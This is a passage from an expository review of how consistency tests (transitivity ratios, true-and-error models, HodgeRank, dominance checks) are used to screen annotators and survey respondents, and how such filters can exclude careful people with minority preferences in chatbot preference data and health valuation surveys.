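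An annotator could do the same by caring most about accuracy in one session and about tone in the next. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Suppose someone prefers x to y on 90% of occasions and y to z on 90%. Both must be true at once on at least 80% of occasions, and on each of those a transitive ranking also puts x above z. So this person has to choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The general condition is the triangle inequality:

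p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

Here p(x,y) is the share of times the person chooses x over y. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. Someone with shares of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails this test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants. Six violated at least one of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, but only one participant's violation was clearly more than sampling error, and another's was borderline. The participant in the table above violated six of the inequalities, each by at most 0.15. With 20 choices per pair, a person who only switches between rankings could easily violate an inequality by that much by chance.

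They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles that all had the same average payout, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. Of the 54 tests (18 people, three sets), two showed a significant violation, slightly fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. But both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, which is hard to attribute to chance.

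The experiment also shows that counting cycles is a poor way to identify such a person. Regenwetter and colleagues counted the cyclic triads in each of the 20 rounds of choices, and these counts convert directly into TSRs. Seven of the 54 sets of choices score below 0.8, but six of them are compatible with transitive rankings that change over time. The student with the significant violations scores 0.77 on one set of gambles and 0.86 on the other, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have excluded the student on the first set but not the second.

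The same 18 students produced cycles in about 11% of triads when the prizes were cash and in under 3% when they were goods. They probably had clearer preferences among sandwiches and movies than among sums of money with finely adjusted odds.

### Repeating each choice to measure errors

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum accepts much of this criticism and calls the evidence against transitivity underwhelming, but he also rejects the triangle inequality as a test. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines a person who compares A, B and C in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. Overall, the person prefers A to B in 66% of rounds, B to C in 66% and A to C in 34%. The first two shares minus the third equal 0.98, so the person passes the test even though the preferences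 in every round are circular.

Errors can also cause the opposite mistake. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe someone with one fixed ranking, x over y over z, who slips on 5% of the choices between neighbours and on 25% of the choices between x and z. This person fails the triangle inequality with no circular preference at all. The four cases side by side:

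| Person | p(x,y), p(y,z), p(x,z) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who moves between rankings | 67%, 67%, 33% | Violated | 1.00, passes |
| Person whose every round is circular | 66%, 66%, 34% | Violated | 0.98, passes |
| Person with one ranking and uneven slips | 95%, 95%, 75% | Satisfied | 1.15, fails |
| Person whom no mixture of rankings fits | 90%, 90%, 70% | Satisfied | 1.10, fails |

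The first two people have nearly the same shares but choose very differently. To tell such people apart, Birnbaum looks at the whole pattern of choices in each round instead of the separate shares. This is no longer possible for Tversky's participants, because only their shares survive.

Birnbaum and his collaborators analyse such patterns with the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be circular, stay fixed during a session, and that each answer has some chance of being a slip, which can differ from pair to pair. Each person judges every pair twice in the session, with other questions in between.

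The second judgement makes it possible to measure slips separately from preferences. Suppose 100 people choose twice between S and R, and 18 of them switch. As in any repeat check, the chance of a switch is 2e(1 − e), whichever option a person prefers, so 18 switches point to a slip rate e of 10%. If p is the share who truly prefer S, the share who choose S both times is:

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

The first term covers people who prefer S and never slip, and the second covers people who prefer R and slip twice. If 57 of the 100 chose S both times, p is 70%.

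With three pairs, the model estimates what share of people hold each of the six possible rankings and each of the two possible cycles. The estimates for cycles depend heavily on how many people give the same cycle twice. At a slip rate of 10%, someone with a real cycle has a 53% chance of giving it twice, because they have to give all six answers without a slip. Someone with a ranking has a less than 1% chance of giving the same cycle twice, because they have to make the same mistake on both occasions and no others.

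*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) applies this model to the choices of 100 people who judged 11 triads of gambles twice. One triad consisted of a certain £10 (Y), a gamble with two chances in three of £15 and otherwise £3 (X), and a gamble with one chance in three of £27 and otherwise £5 (Z). Twenty-six people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z both times, and nobody gave the opposite cycle twice. The model estimates that 51% truly held the cycle, though it fits this triad badly. For two other triads, it fits well and the estimates are 34% and 38%. The average estimate across all 11 triads is 18%.

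These cycles are hard to explain as carelessness, but they ran in the opposite direction from the one the experimenters' own theory predicted for these gambles. They were not entirely stable either. Between the two rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles in each triad, and the number who gave the common cycle in the triad with the £10 gamble fell from 59 to 39. Some of the people who gave it may have changed their minds once they had to rank the gambles, which the model assumes nobody does.

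### Answering times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times as evidence. Across many kinds of decision, people choose more slowly and make more errors when they value the options almost equally. If errors caused most intransitive cycles, those cycles should usually contain at least one slow choice.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on two existing datasets of choices between gambles. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the second, 30 people judged ten pairs 20 times each while in a brain scanner. Participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.56% of the possible cycles in the first dataset and 15.42% in the second. The researchers counted a choice as fast if a person's average time for that pair was below that person's own median time for all decisions. In the first dataset, 54% of the violations involved only fast choices, compared with 90% in the second.

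This is suggestive, and they go on to a stricter test. It counts a preference for x over y as revealed only if x was chosen at least as often as y among the answers given within every possible deadline, such as one second, two seconds or three seconds. They prove that if stronger preferences produce faster answers and errors cancel out on average, no pattern of errors can make the wrong option pass. Under those assumptions, a cycle in which every preference is revealed must reflect real preferences rather than errors.

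Two participants from the brain-scanner data had similar cycles but different test results. One made the three choices that form the cycle 55%, 80% and 60% of the time, but the last preference failed the test at some deadlines, so errors could explain the cycle. The other made them 65%, 90% and 60% of the time, and all three preferences passed.

The strict test is much harder to pass. Every preference was revealed in only 21% of possible cycles in the first collection and 54% in the second.

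| | 60 people, 960 choices each | 30 people in a brain scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Violations as a share of cycles with every preference revealed | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that pass the strict test | 19.24% | 39.58% |

Errors therefore remain a possible explanation for most of the original violations. The proof also concerns exact frequencies and times, whereas Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimate them from a limited number of choices and do not test whether a lead could be due to chance. If someone clicks at random 20 times, one option stays level or ahead at every deadline about 35% of the time, so some of the revealed preferences and cycles could be due to chance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues released the study as a working paper.

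The original experimenters scored each person in the brain-scanner study on an index of intransitivity and labelled 18 of the 30 intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reached different results by comparing models of how each person chose. They found strong support for a model that allows circular preferences in six of the 18 and for a transitive model in three, and could not decide about the other nine. They also found signs of circular preferences in one person who had not been labelled intransitive. If the two papers number the participants alike, the person whose cycle passed the strict test of answering times is one of those Brown and colleagues class as transitive.

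In paid annotation, fast cycles are not safe evidence of firm preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that inattention makes answers slower, and they found no more transitivity violations in the second half of a session than in the first. Their argument covers a tired participant whose mind wanders, but an annotator who clicks through without reading can produce fast cycles with no preference behind them. A team could not tell from response times alone whether a cycle of quick answers in a preference dataset reflected a firm preference or spam.

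### From gambles to chatbot answers

The experiments make it likely that a minority of people have real circular preferences for some gambles. They do not show how common such preferences are when people compare texts. Experimenters pick gambles with two attributes that pull in opposite directions, and choose the gaps between the gambles to encourage cycles. Answers to a chatbot question have many attributes, which often rise and fall together because one answer is better overall.

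Tversky's rule can still be applied to comparisons between answers. Suppose answer A has one factual error and reads stiffly, B has two errors and reads better, and C has three errors and reads best. An annotator who ignores a difference of one error, but not of two, and otherwise chooses the answer that reads better will pick B over A, C over B and A over C. Her choices are intransitive even though she has read all three answers in full and would choose the same way again.

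An annotator can also produce a cycle without overlooking anything. Tversky described a more general way of choosing, the additive difference model, in which a person compares the options attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, this guarantees transitive choices only if the importance of each difference is proportional to its size. If a large gap in accuracy counts for more than twice as much as a gap half its size, cycles can appear. The annotator who picks whichever answer wins on two of three criteria is an extreme case.

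This second explanation has held up better than the first. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified additive difference model to data from Tversky's experiment and six replications. The model described most individuals well and predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity in many of them. However, *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) points out that the two accounts are hard to separate because both can produce the same cycles.

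Both explanations depend on people comparing options one attribute at a time, and the way a task presents its options can encourage or discourage this. Tversky expected people to be more transitive when they see each option as a whole, and three experiments in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) support him. Some participants violated transitivity even by the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but people were transitive much more often when the display helped them judge each option as a whole. A chatbot answer is one continuous text, which should favour whole judgements and make cycles rarer than with gambles. A form that asks annotators to compare two answers on accuracy, then tone, then completeness might have the opposite effect, although these experiments did not test this.

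Annotation teams can rarely copy the designs that test whether an individual's preferences are intransitive. Repeating each of three pairs twenty times requires 60 judgements for one triad. This takes a few minutes with gambles, since participants in the two collections with recorded times took 1.5 to 2 seconds per gamble. It would take two hours with chatbot answers, if reading and comparing each pair takes two minutes. People also remember texts better than odds, so they might only repeat their earlier judgements. The time someone spends on a pair of answers also depends on the answers' length and the person's reading speed, which would obscure the small differences that the answering-time method relies on.

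The true-and-error design needs fewer judgements, only six per person for two rounds of a triad. Its power depends on how often people make errors. The repeat check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied an error rate of about 20%. At that rate, someone whose real preferences form a cycle would report it in both rounds 26% of the time, while someone with a ranking would report the same cycle twice 1.7% of the time. If one annotator in ten really held a cycle, about 63% of those who repeated one would be reporting a real preference. That percentage is too low to classify any single annotator reliably, but with enough annotators a team could estimate how many of the cycles in its data are errors. Few preference datasets contain the repeated judgements needed for this, although some collections of chatbot ratings come close enough for the reanalyses of AI safety ratings discussed later.

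## Consistency thresholds in working annotation systems

Most annotation teams can't afford laboratory designs that repeat every question many times. A transitivity check needs only one round of answers, and researchers at Taiwan's Academia Sinica used such a check to decide whom to pay.

### Payment for transitive answers

Chen and colleagues built their website, Quadrant of Euphoria, for studies of audio and video quality. In a typical run, an annotator compared six versions of the same clip, such as a song at six levels of compression, in 15 pairs. They heard one version while holding down the space bar and the other after releasing it, and could switch as often as they liked before choosing.

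Chen and colleagues paid online annotators only for runs with a TSR of at least 0.8, which they thought an attentive person could reach without difficulty. They set this rule because nobody supervised the annotators, and someone who clicked at random could finish more runs in an hour than someone who listened. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small jobs, a qualifying run earned about 15 cents and any other run earned nothing. Usually about 60% to 70% of runs qualified, and nobody complained about the rule.

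About 40% of random runs would pass a cut-off of 0.8 if TSR were the share of triads that are not cyclic. But the low scores that Wu and colleagues, from the same group, reported for untrustworthy runs suggest that the website counted chains of two choices instead. If *d* of the 20 triads are cyclic, counting chains gives:

TSR = (20 − d) / (20 + 2d)

One cyclic triad gives a TSR of 0.86, and two give 0.75, so a cut-off of 0.8 allowed at most one cyclic triad out of 20. Only about 5% of random runs are that consistent, so random clicking would have earned less than a cent per run on average. The rule also penalized honest mistakes heavily. An annotator who followed a ranking from A to F on every pair except A and D, where they picked D, would create two cyclic triads and lose the whole payment.

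Wu and colleagues later replaced the 0.8 threshold with one they derived from data, requiring a TSR above 0.75. With six clips, no score lies between 0.75 and 0.86, so if they counted chains, the new rule excluded the same runs as the old one.

To derive the threshold, they first decided which of their 1,094 runs were untrustworthy. They flagged a run if its last two answers came too quickly, or if it contradicted the consensus on any of the five pairs with the largest differences in quality. A TSR of 0.75 separated flagged from unflagged runs best, with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 14%. These rates measure how well TSR reproduces the two flags, one of which tests agreement with other people.

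That does little harm with compressed songs, since few people prefer the worst recording. With chatbot answers, the same procedure could label minority preferences as untrustworthy. If 10% of attentive annotators really hold the minority view on each of the five clearest pairs, and their views on different pairs are independent, the consensus test flags 41% of attentive annotators.

### When the clips are hard to tell apart

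The share of runs that Wu and colleagues excluded varied widely between their four studies.

| What annotators compared | Annotators | Runs | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with lost data, two encoding methods | 66 | 135 | 26% |
| Video in three formats at two sizes | 141 | 300 | 27% |
| A song at six compression levels | 124 | 262 | 49% |
| Damaged video, two repair methods | 173 | 397 | 54% |

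Damaged video probably didn't attract twice as many cheats as damaged speech. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the two repair methods, and they attributed the low pass rate to the difficulty of telling the clips apart. The song study had a similar problem, because each extra step in quality brought a smaller improvement towards the top of the range.

The best evidence comes from laboratory staff, who had no reason to click at random because Wu and colleagues paid them $8 an hour whatever their TSR. On the damaged video, 31% of their runs still failed to qualify, compared with about 65% online. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to practice, since laboratory staff made an average of 138 comparisons each in this study and online annotators made 26.

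An attentive listener can fail the consistency check by guessing between clips that sound the same. The table is for a listener who guesses within one group of indistinguishable clips, judges every other pair correctly, and is allowed at most one cyclic triad.

| Clips the listener cannot tell apart | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 100% |
| 4 of 6 | 63% |
| 5 of 6 | 23% |
| All 6 | 5% |

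If everyone in the crowd were honest but could not tell four or five of the clips apart, the pass rate would be similar to the 35% seen online, so the pass rate alone cannot show how many people were careless.

In the song study, the threshold excluded 128 runs, but only 82 runs in the whole study contradicted the consensus on any of the five clearest pairs. At least 46 of the excluded runs therefore got all five right. Someone clicking at random would do this once in 32 attempts, so most of these 46 must have come from people who listened to at least the easy pairs. Wu and colleagues recognise that such a person may be unable to hear small differences, or may answer the easy pairs honestly and guess the rest to save time. A transitivity check treats both alike, even though the first deserves to be paid.

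Excluding both may still be reasonable when the aim is to rank the clips, since neither contributes much information about the close pairs. But it also hides how many listeners cannot tell two repair methods apart. If half cannot, an engineer choosing between the methods would want to know, and the remaining runs make the difference look clearer than it is to most people.

Some of the same researchers drew the opposite conclusion from inconsistent answers in a study of online games. In *Online Game QoE Evaluation using Paired Comparisons*, Chang, Chen and colleagues had five students play shooting games while the network connection switched between two settings every five seconds. The combined answers failed some consistency checks when the settings differed only in how much the delay fluctuated. Chang and colleagues concluded that the players couldn't feel the difference, and treated this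 as a finding about the games. They had only five players and had recruited them personally, so carelessness was a less obvious explanation than it is with an anonymous crowd.

The subject of the questions matters too. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, asked people to choose among and rank policies from that year's French and Brazilian presidential elections. In France 82.6% of triads were transitive and in Brazil 74.6%, so France was above the 0.8 threshold and Brazil below it. But when participants saw the same pair again, they gave the same order 89.2% of the time in Brazil and 79.2% in France.

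If independent slips caused all the inconsistency, the Brazilian repeat rate would imply cycles in about 5% of triads, but the actual figure was 25%. The gap is large, although the 5% is only a rough estimate because the formula assumes separate pairs and many of the choices came from lists that people had sorted. The Brazilian participants look no better than random clickers on transitivity, even though they look more reliable than the French on the repeat check.

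### HodgeRank and incomplete comparisons

The Academia Sinica rule requires each annotator to judge every pair. Xu, Huang and colleagues needed a check without this requirement for *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*. They had ten videos in 16 versions each, which made 1,200 pairs. Viewing them all would take one person 10 to 14 hours, so each of the 209 annotators judged only some of the pairs.

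HodgeRank, a method that they took from earlier work on ranking, splits a set of choices into a part that a ranking explains and a part that runs in cycles. It looks for the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))²

The sum covers the pairs that the annotator judged. Y(i,j) is 1 if they preferred item i to item j and −1 if they preferred j. The differences between the best scores form the ranking part, and the rest of Y is the cyclic part. HodgeRank divides the cyclic part into cycles among three items and longer cycles that contain no complete triad. An annotator's inconsistency is the sum of the squared values in the cyclic part divided by the sum of the squared values of Y.

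Suppose an annotator judges only four pairs among four answers and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. They have not judged all three pairs in any triad, so they have no TSR. HodgeRank still detects the cycle. Its best-fitting scores for the four answers are all equal, so the ranking part is zero and the inconsistency is 100%.

The measure can also score annotators as inconsistent when they follow a ranking perfectly, which matters if it is used to exclude people. If the annotator had preferred A to D, their choices would have matched the ranking A, B, C, D, but their inconsistency would still be 25%. The scores should put A three steps above D, but a two-way choice records every preference as one step, and HodgeRank counts the mismatch as cyclic. Someone who judges all 120 pairs among 16 versions and follows one ranking throughout gets 29%. The measure also misses careless answers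 when an annotator's pairs happen to form no loop, because the inconsistency is then always 0%.

An annotator's inconsistency depends on which pairs they received as well as on how they answered. Xu and colleagues compared ten annotators who had each judged an incomplete set of pairs for one video, and found two with much higher inconsistency than the rest. Those two annotators' records suggested carelessness or a noisy environment. Xu and colleagues call the example preliminary, because setting a proper cut-off would require knowing how inconsistency is distributed under different conditions. A fairer comparison would measure each annotator's inconsistency against what a perfect ranking would produce on the same pairs.

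In *Online HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Crowdsourceable QoE Evaluation*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2013) present a later version that handles answers as they arrive and can track cycles among three items in real time. They tested it on 23,097 comparisons from 186 people. They note that preferences can vary between comparisons because people attend to different features, as well as because of noise and lapses of attention. The size of the cyclic part does not show which of these causes produced it.

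For chatbot data, HodgeRank would help where an annotator judges several overlapping pairs of answers to the same prompt. With only two answers per prompt, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the comparisons can't form a loop, so every annotator's measured inconsistency is zero.

### Ties

A threshold also depends on whether annotators may call two items equal. Hui and Berberich tested this with 12 search queries and 12 web pages for each, which gave 66 pairs and 220 triads per query. At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view, giving accurate annotators more weight to break deadlocks. When annotators had to choose a winner, 96% of triads were transitive, and no query fell below 91%. When they could also declare a tie, the average was 75%, with queries ranging from 60% to 93%.

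Almost all of the difference came from the ties themselves.

| Ties in the triad | Average number of triads per query | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 98% |
| One | 108 | 90% |
| Two or three | 65 | 32% |

If A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C, so a triad with exactly two ties always violates it. The 32% therefore means that when two pairs were tied, the third was also tied only about a third of the time. Triads with exactly two ties account for about four fifths of all the violations.

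A careful annotator can produce this pattern. Page A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with each difference too small to mention, while the difference between A and C is large enough to notice. Tversky's students similarly ignored small differences in odds. A cut-off that treats these triads as errors penalises people for using the tie button as intended.

These results also describe majority judgments, and different people usually judged the three pairs in a triad. Hui and Berberich found that annotators disagreed mainly about whether a difference was large enough to count. If one annotator calls A and B equal, and another who notices smaller differences prefers A to C, the combined answers can violate transitivity even though each annotator is consistent.

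Amidei recommended allowing ties because they lower the score that an annotator clicking at random can expect. But in Hui and Berberich's results, the same 0.8 threshold that forced choices easily meet would reject the majority judgements on 8 of the 12 queries once ties are allowed. A team that allows ties could exclude triads with two or more ties, or count only cycles of strict preferences as violations.

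### A filter that enforces its own assumption

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proposed a different kind of consistency check. Annotators read or view several outputs from two AI systems, X and Y, and then estimate the chance that X is better than Y. The method assumes that this chance and the chance that Y is better than X add up to 100% (complementarity). To test whether annotators understand probability, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking both questions and removing anyone whose two answers ever add up to more than 110%, such as 70% and 60%. The check doesn't test transitivity because it concerns a single pair of systems.

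One study tested a consistency filter on images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One system gave DALL-E the original description, such as "ball on a chair", and the other shuffled the words first. Sixty annotators compared the two systems four times, after seeing one, two, four and eight images from each, without knowing that the systems were the same every time. Only 29 annotators remained after the study applied the filter and excluded non-native English speakers and people who had submitted more than once.

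All the estimates already favoured the original descriptions before filtering. After filtering, the preference was stronger and the answers to the two questions were nearly symmetric. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend the filter for both reasons, writing that it "restores the symmetry" that complementarity requires.

These two improvements prove little. Suppose 30 people say there is an 80% chance that X is better and a 20% chance that Y is. Another 30 misunderstand the task and answer 80% to both questions. The averages are 80% for X and 50% for Y, which are not symmetrical and don't show a clear preference. The filter removes the second group, and the averages become 80% and 20%. The effect is now larger and the symmetry is perfect, but only because the filter removed everyone who violated the assumption.

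So symmetry among the remaining annotators is evidence that people's answers are complementary, but very weak evidence, because the filter works in only one direction. Someone who answers 30% to both questions stays in, and if many people did so, the filtered averages would still add up to well under 100%. A real test of complementarity has to include everyone who took part. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report elsewhere in the paper that the choice between the two questions makes no significant difference. If that result rests on the filtered annotators, as the appendix suggests, a team that skips the filter cannot rely on it.

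The conclusion about the images is better supported. There was good reason to expect scrambled descriptions to produce worse pictures, however annotators used percentages, and the unfiltered answers already suggested that they did. The method also worked without the filter in the paper's main experiment, where 90 annotators compared stories by a human writer and four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Their answers matched all five results the researchers expected from earlier work.

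The same circularity affects the Academia Sinica studies. Chen and colleagues cite an average TSR of at least 0.96 among qualifying runs as a sign that online annotators can match a laboratory. But if a qualifying run can contain at most one cyclic triad, the average could not have fallen below 0.86. The broad agreement between online and laboratory quality scores is better evidence, because the filter did not guarantee it.

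An annotator who misuses percentages may still have a preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise teams to recruit annotators who represent the population they want to learn about, and a filter that removes many of them for poor understanding of probability works against this. A team could instead ask the annotators it would have removed which system they prefer, and check whether their choices differ from everyone else's.

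Their recruitment also favoured agreement, independently of the filter. In the instructions for the story experiment, the researchers warned annotators that they would reject work if the answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". This gave annotators with unusual taste in stories a reason to guess what others would say. Both experiments admitted only people with an approval rate above 98% on earlier jobs, so one rejection in 50 was enough to exclude someone. If other teams reject work for failing a consistency or agreement check, the people who fail are also missing from later studies without such a check.

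### How AI developers choose annotators

To choose annotators for InstructGPT, described in a 2022 paper, OpenAI tested how well applicants agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Because this kind of screening happens before data collection, rejected applicants' judgements are never collected, so nobody can later add them back and compare the results. Tests with known errors can separately measure how accurately agreement identifies poor annotators.

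A cut-off of this kind can exclude a careful person with moderately unusual taste. Suppose an applicant matches the researchers on 80% of pairs where taste plays no role. On one pair in five, the applicant prefers the blunter answer and the researchers prefer the gentler one, so they match on only 20% of those. Overall agreement is 68%, and the applicant fails. Another applicant with the same error rate and the researchers' taste scores 80% and passes. A transitivity check would not separate the two, since about 16% of each applicant's triads would be cyclic if both have stable rankings. The annotators OpenAI screened agreed with each other slightly less than those it hired without the test.

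Newer preference datasets apply their rules after collection. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excludes 16% of judgements, but this figure combines failed attention checks, incomplete answer pairs and other abnormal behaviour. An incomplete pair may be a technical fault, while "abnormal" could cover anything from random clicking to an unusual but sincere pattern of answers.

HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has an explicit rule that removes judgements and pairs rather than annotators. Where five annotators judged a pair, the filter keeps only the three closest scores and discards the other two, even if all five annotators worked carefully. An annotator whose taste differs from the majority's can stay on the project and be paid for every judgement while the filter repeatedly drops their scores. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how often each annotator's scores were dropped, because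 a count of excluded annotators would not show it.

None of these three projects could have used a TSR threshold on its preference data, because none had one person judge all three pairs in a triad separately. Their papers therefore provide no evidence that AI developers pay or exclude annotators based on transitivity, as the Academia Sinica group did. They also contain no information about the exclusion rules used for today's leading commercial chatbots or how many annotators those rules remove.

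## Surveys: which respondents fail consistency tests and what removing them changes

Health economists often publish their exclusion rules in full, and some also report who failed them and how removing those respondents changed the results. Their surveys help governments decide which treatments to pay for, partly by measuring how bad the public considers different illnesses, so the respondents have to represent the public. Health economists therefore met early the problem that a rule makes the sample less representative if it removes some kinds of people more often than others.

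Many of these surveys use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A five-digit code gives the level of problems on each dimension, with 1 meaning none. In the older version, which has three levels, 21111 means moderate problems with mobility and no others. Researchers survey the public to give each state a value, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Multiplying the value by the years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, and a health service can compare that gain with the treatment's price.

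### Time trade-offs, choices and dominance

In a time trade-off, a respondent compares ten years in some state of ill health with a shorter time in full health. The shorter time changes from question to question until both options seem equally good. If the respondent considers seven healthy years as good as ten years in the state, the state's value is 0.7. People who consider a state worse than death answer a different version of the question, which gives a value below 0.

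In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between hypothetical options that differ on a few listed attributes. Föhn (2025), in *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision-Making*, showed Swiss adults pairs of options for organising basic medical care, which differed in opening hours, who treats the patient, the effect on monthly insurance premiums, and several other attributes. Föhn then used a statistical model to estimate from the choices how much each attribute mattered. The task resembles an annotator's comparison of two chatbot answers, except that the researchers wrote the options and know exactly how they differ.

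When researchers know the attributes of each option, they can use a dominance test. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, and a respondent who chooses the dominated option fails. The same idea works for time trade-offs. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, give the example of a respondent who values health state 11121 below 22321, although 22321 is worse on three dimensions and better on none.

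| Test | What counts as failing | Someone with an unusual but stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Preferring an option that is worse in some way and better in none | Can fail |
| Single attribute | Always choosing by one attribute, such as price | Can fail |
| Identical values | Giving every health state the same value | Can fail |
| Repeat check | Choosing differently when the same pair returns | Passes |
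| Transitivity | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | Passes |

A respondent who always picks the cheapest option has a TSR of 1, yet some health economists would have deleted their answers. Another respondent can choose in a circle among three options and still pass every dominance test, if none of the three dominates another. Time trade-offs cannot reveal a cycle, because anyone who gives each health state a number has ranked the states. The "logical inconsistencies" in these surveys are therefore failures of dominance. A dominance test is closer to an attention question than to a transitivity check, since the researcher decides in advance which answer is right.

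### Arguments for and against deletion

Some researchers deleted choices that failed a test of whether people prefer more of a good thing to less, or that seemed to depend on a single attribute. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution because many choices labelled irrational may not be, although they accept that some may be. Deleting them can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and leave too little data for precise estimates.

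They add that random utility theory may be able to account for such answers. In this theory, an option's appeal to a person has a fixed part and a random part that varies from one choice to the next. Suppose that in the Bradley-Terry model, one version of the theory, the dominant option scores 2 points above the dominated one for every respondent. In any single test, 12% of respondents will still pick the dominated option. They differ from the other 88% only by chance, and their remaining answers are just as informative, so excluding these respondents discards useful data without any benefit.

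The argument for deletion is strongest when a respondent has not understood the task. Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012), in *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, argue that such a respondent's answers do not represent their preferences at all. These answers can also distort an average more than they would a vote between two options, where random errors rarely change the winner. Suppose nine people value a mild illness at 0.95 and a tenth, who has misunderstood, values it at 0. The average falls to 0.855, so the loss of health from the illness appears to be 0.145 instead of 0.05, and curing it looks almost three times as valuable. Nobody can make an equally large error in the other direction, because the scale stops at 1. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that inconsistent answers shrink the differences between health states, which makes treatments that move patients between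 states look less valuable than they are.

So the dispute depends on how many of the people who fail a test have misunderstood it. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked respondents to think aloud during a discrete choice experiment. Some respondents failed the standard tests of rationality even though what they said made sense. Some who chose an apparently worse option had assumed something that the description did not state, for instance that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others seemed to decide by a single attribute. Researchers often interpret this as a way to save effort, but these respondents' comments suggested that they cared very much about that attribute.

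An annotator can reason in the same way. She might reject the answer with more references because she suspects the chatbot invented them, and so fail a planted question whose author assumed that more references are better. Think-aloud interviews can reveal such reasons, but they are a poor way to estimate how common carelessness is, because people who have to explain each choice to a researcher probably pay more attention than people who fill in a form alone.

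### Who fails

*Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses of national surveys. Analysts had excluded between 0% and 65% of respondents, and those excluded were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy. The exclusion rules also varied widely. Many analysts excluded people who valued fewer than three health states or gave every state the same value. Some definitions also consider the size of an inconsistency. For example, *Valuing health states* classes a logical inconsistency as serious only if the two values differ by at least 0.5.

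Föhn's Swiss survey gives more detail because she kept everyone who failed. She showed 4,745 people one of their pairs twice, and 26% changed their choice. Failure was more common among people with low education and among those with low health literacy, meaning difficulty finding and using health information. She notes that learning or fatigue during the survey may also have changed people's answers. A single repeat is a weak test of any individual. Half of those who clicked at random would pass, and if every respondent slipped on 15% of choices, about 26% would fail.

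Removing a group changes the result only if its members also have different preferences, and in Switzerland less educated people did. For an acute health problem, Föhn's model divided respondents into two classes. The larger class, about 64% of respondents, cared most about seeing a doctor, and less educated people were more likely to belong to it. The smaller class cared most about insurance premiums. Excluding those who failed would therefore have given somewhat more weight to premiums. When Föhn repeated the analysis with only those who passed, the estimates changed somewhat but her main conclusions did not. She used the full sample because research for public policy needs to represent the population, though she did exclude 358 people who finished in less than half the median time.

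Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used a test much closer to a transitivity check. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide points between two accounts, X and Y, in 25 rounds with different exchange rates. A computer then picked one round and one account at random and paid out the points in that account for that round.

Suppose that in one round a respondent can have up to 100 points in X, up to 50 in Y, or a mixture. She takes 20 in X and 40 in Y, although she could have had 40 in X and 20 in Y with some of her budget left over. In another round the limits are 50 in X and 100 in Y, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y, although she could have had 20 in X and 40 in Y, again with some budget left over. She has preferred each mixture to the other. On a scale where 1 means no contradictions, her consistency score for these two rounds is 0.8, because the contradiction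 disappears if both budgets shrink by a fifth.

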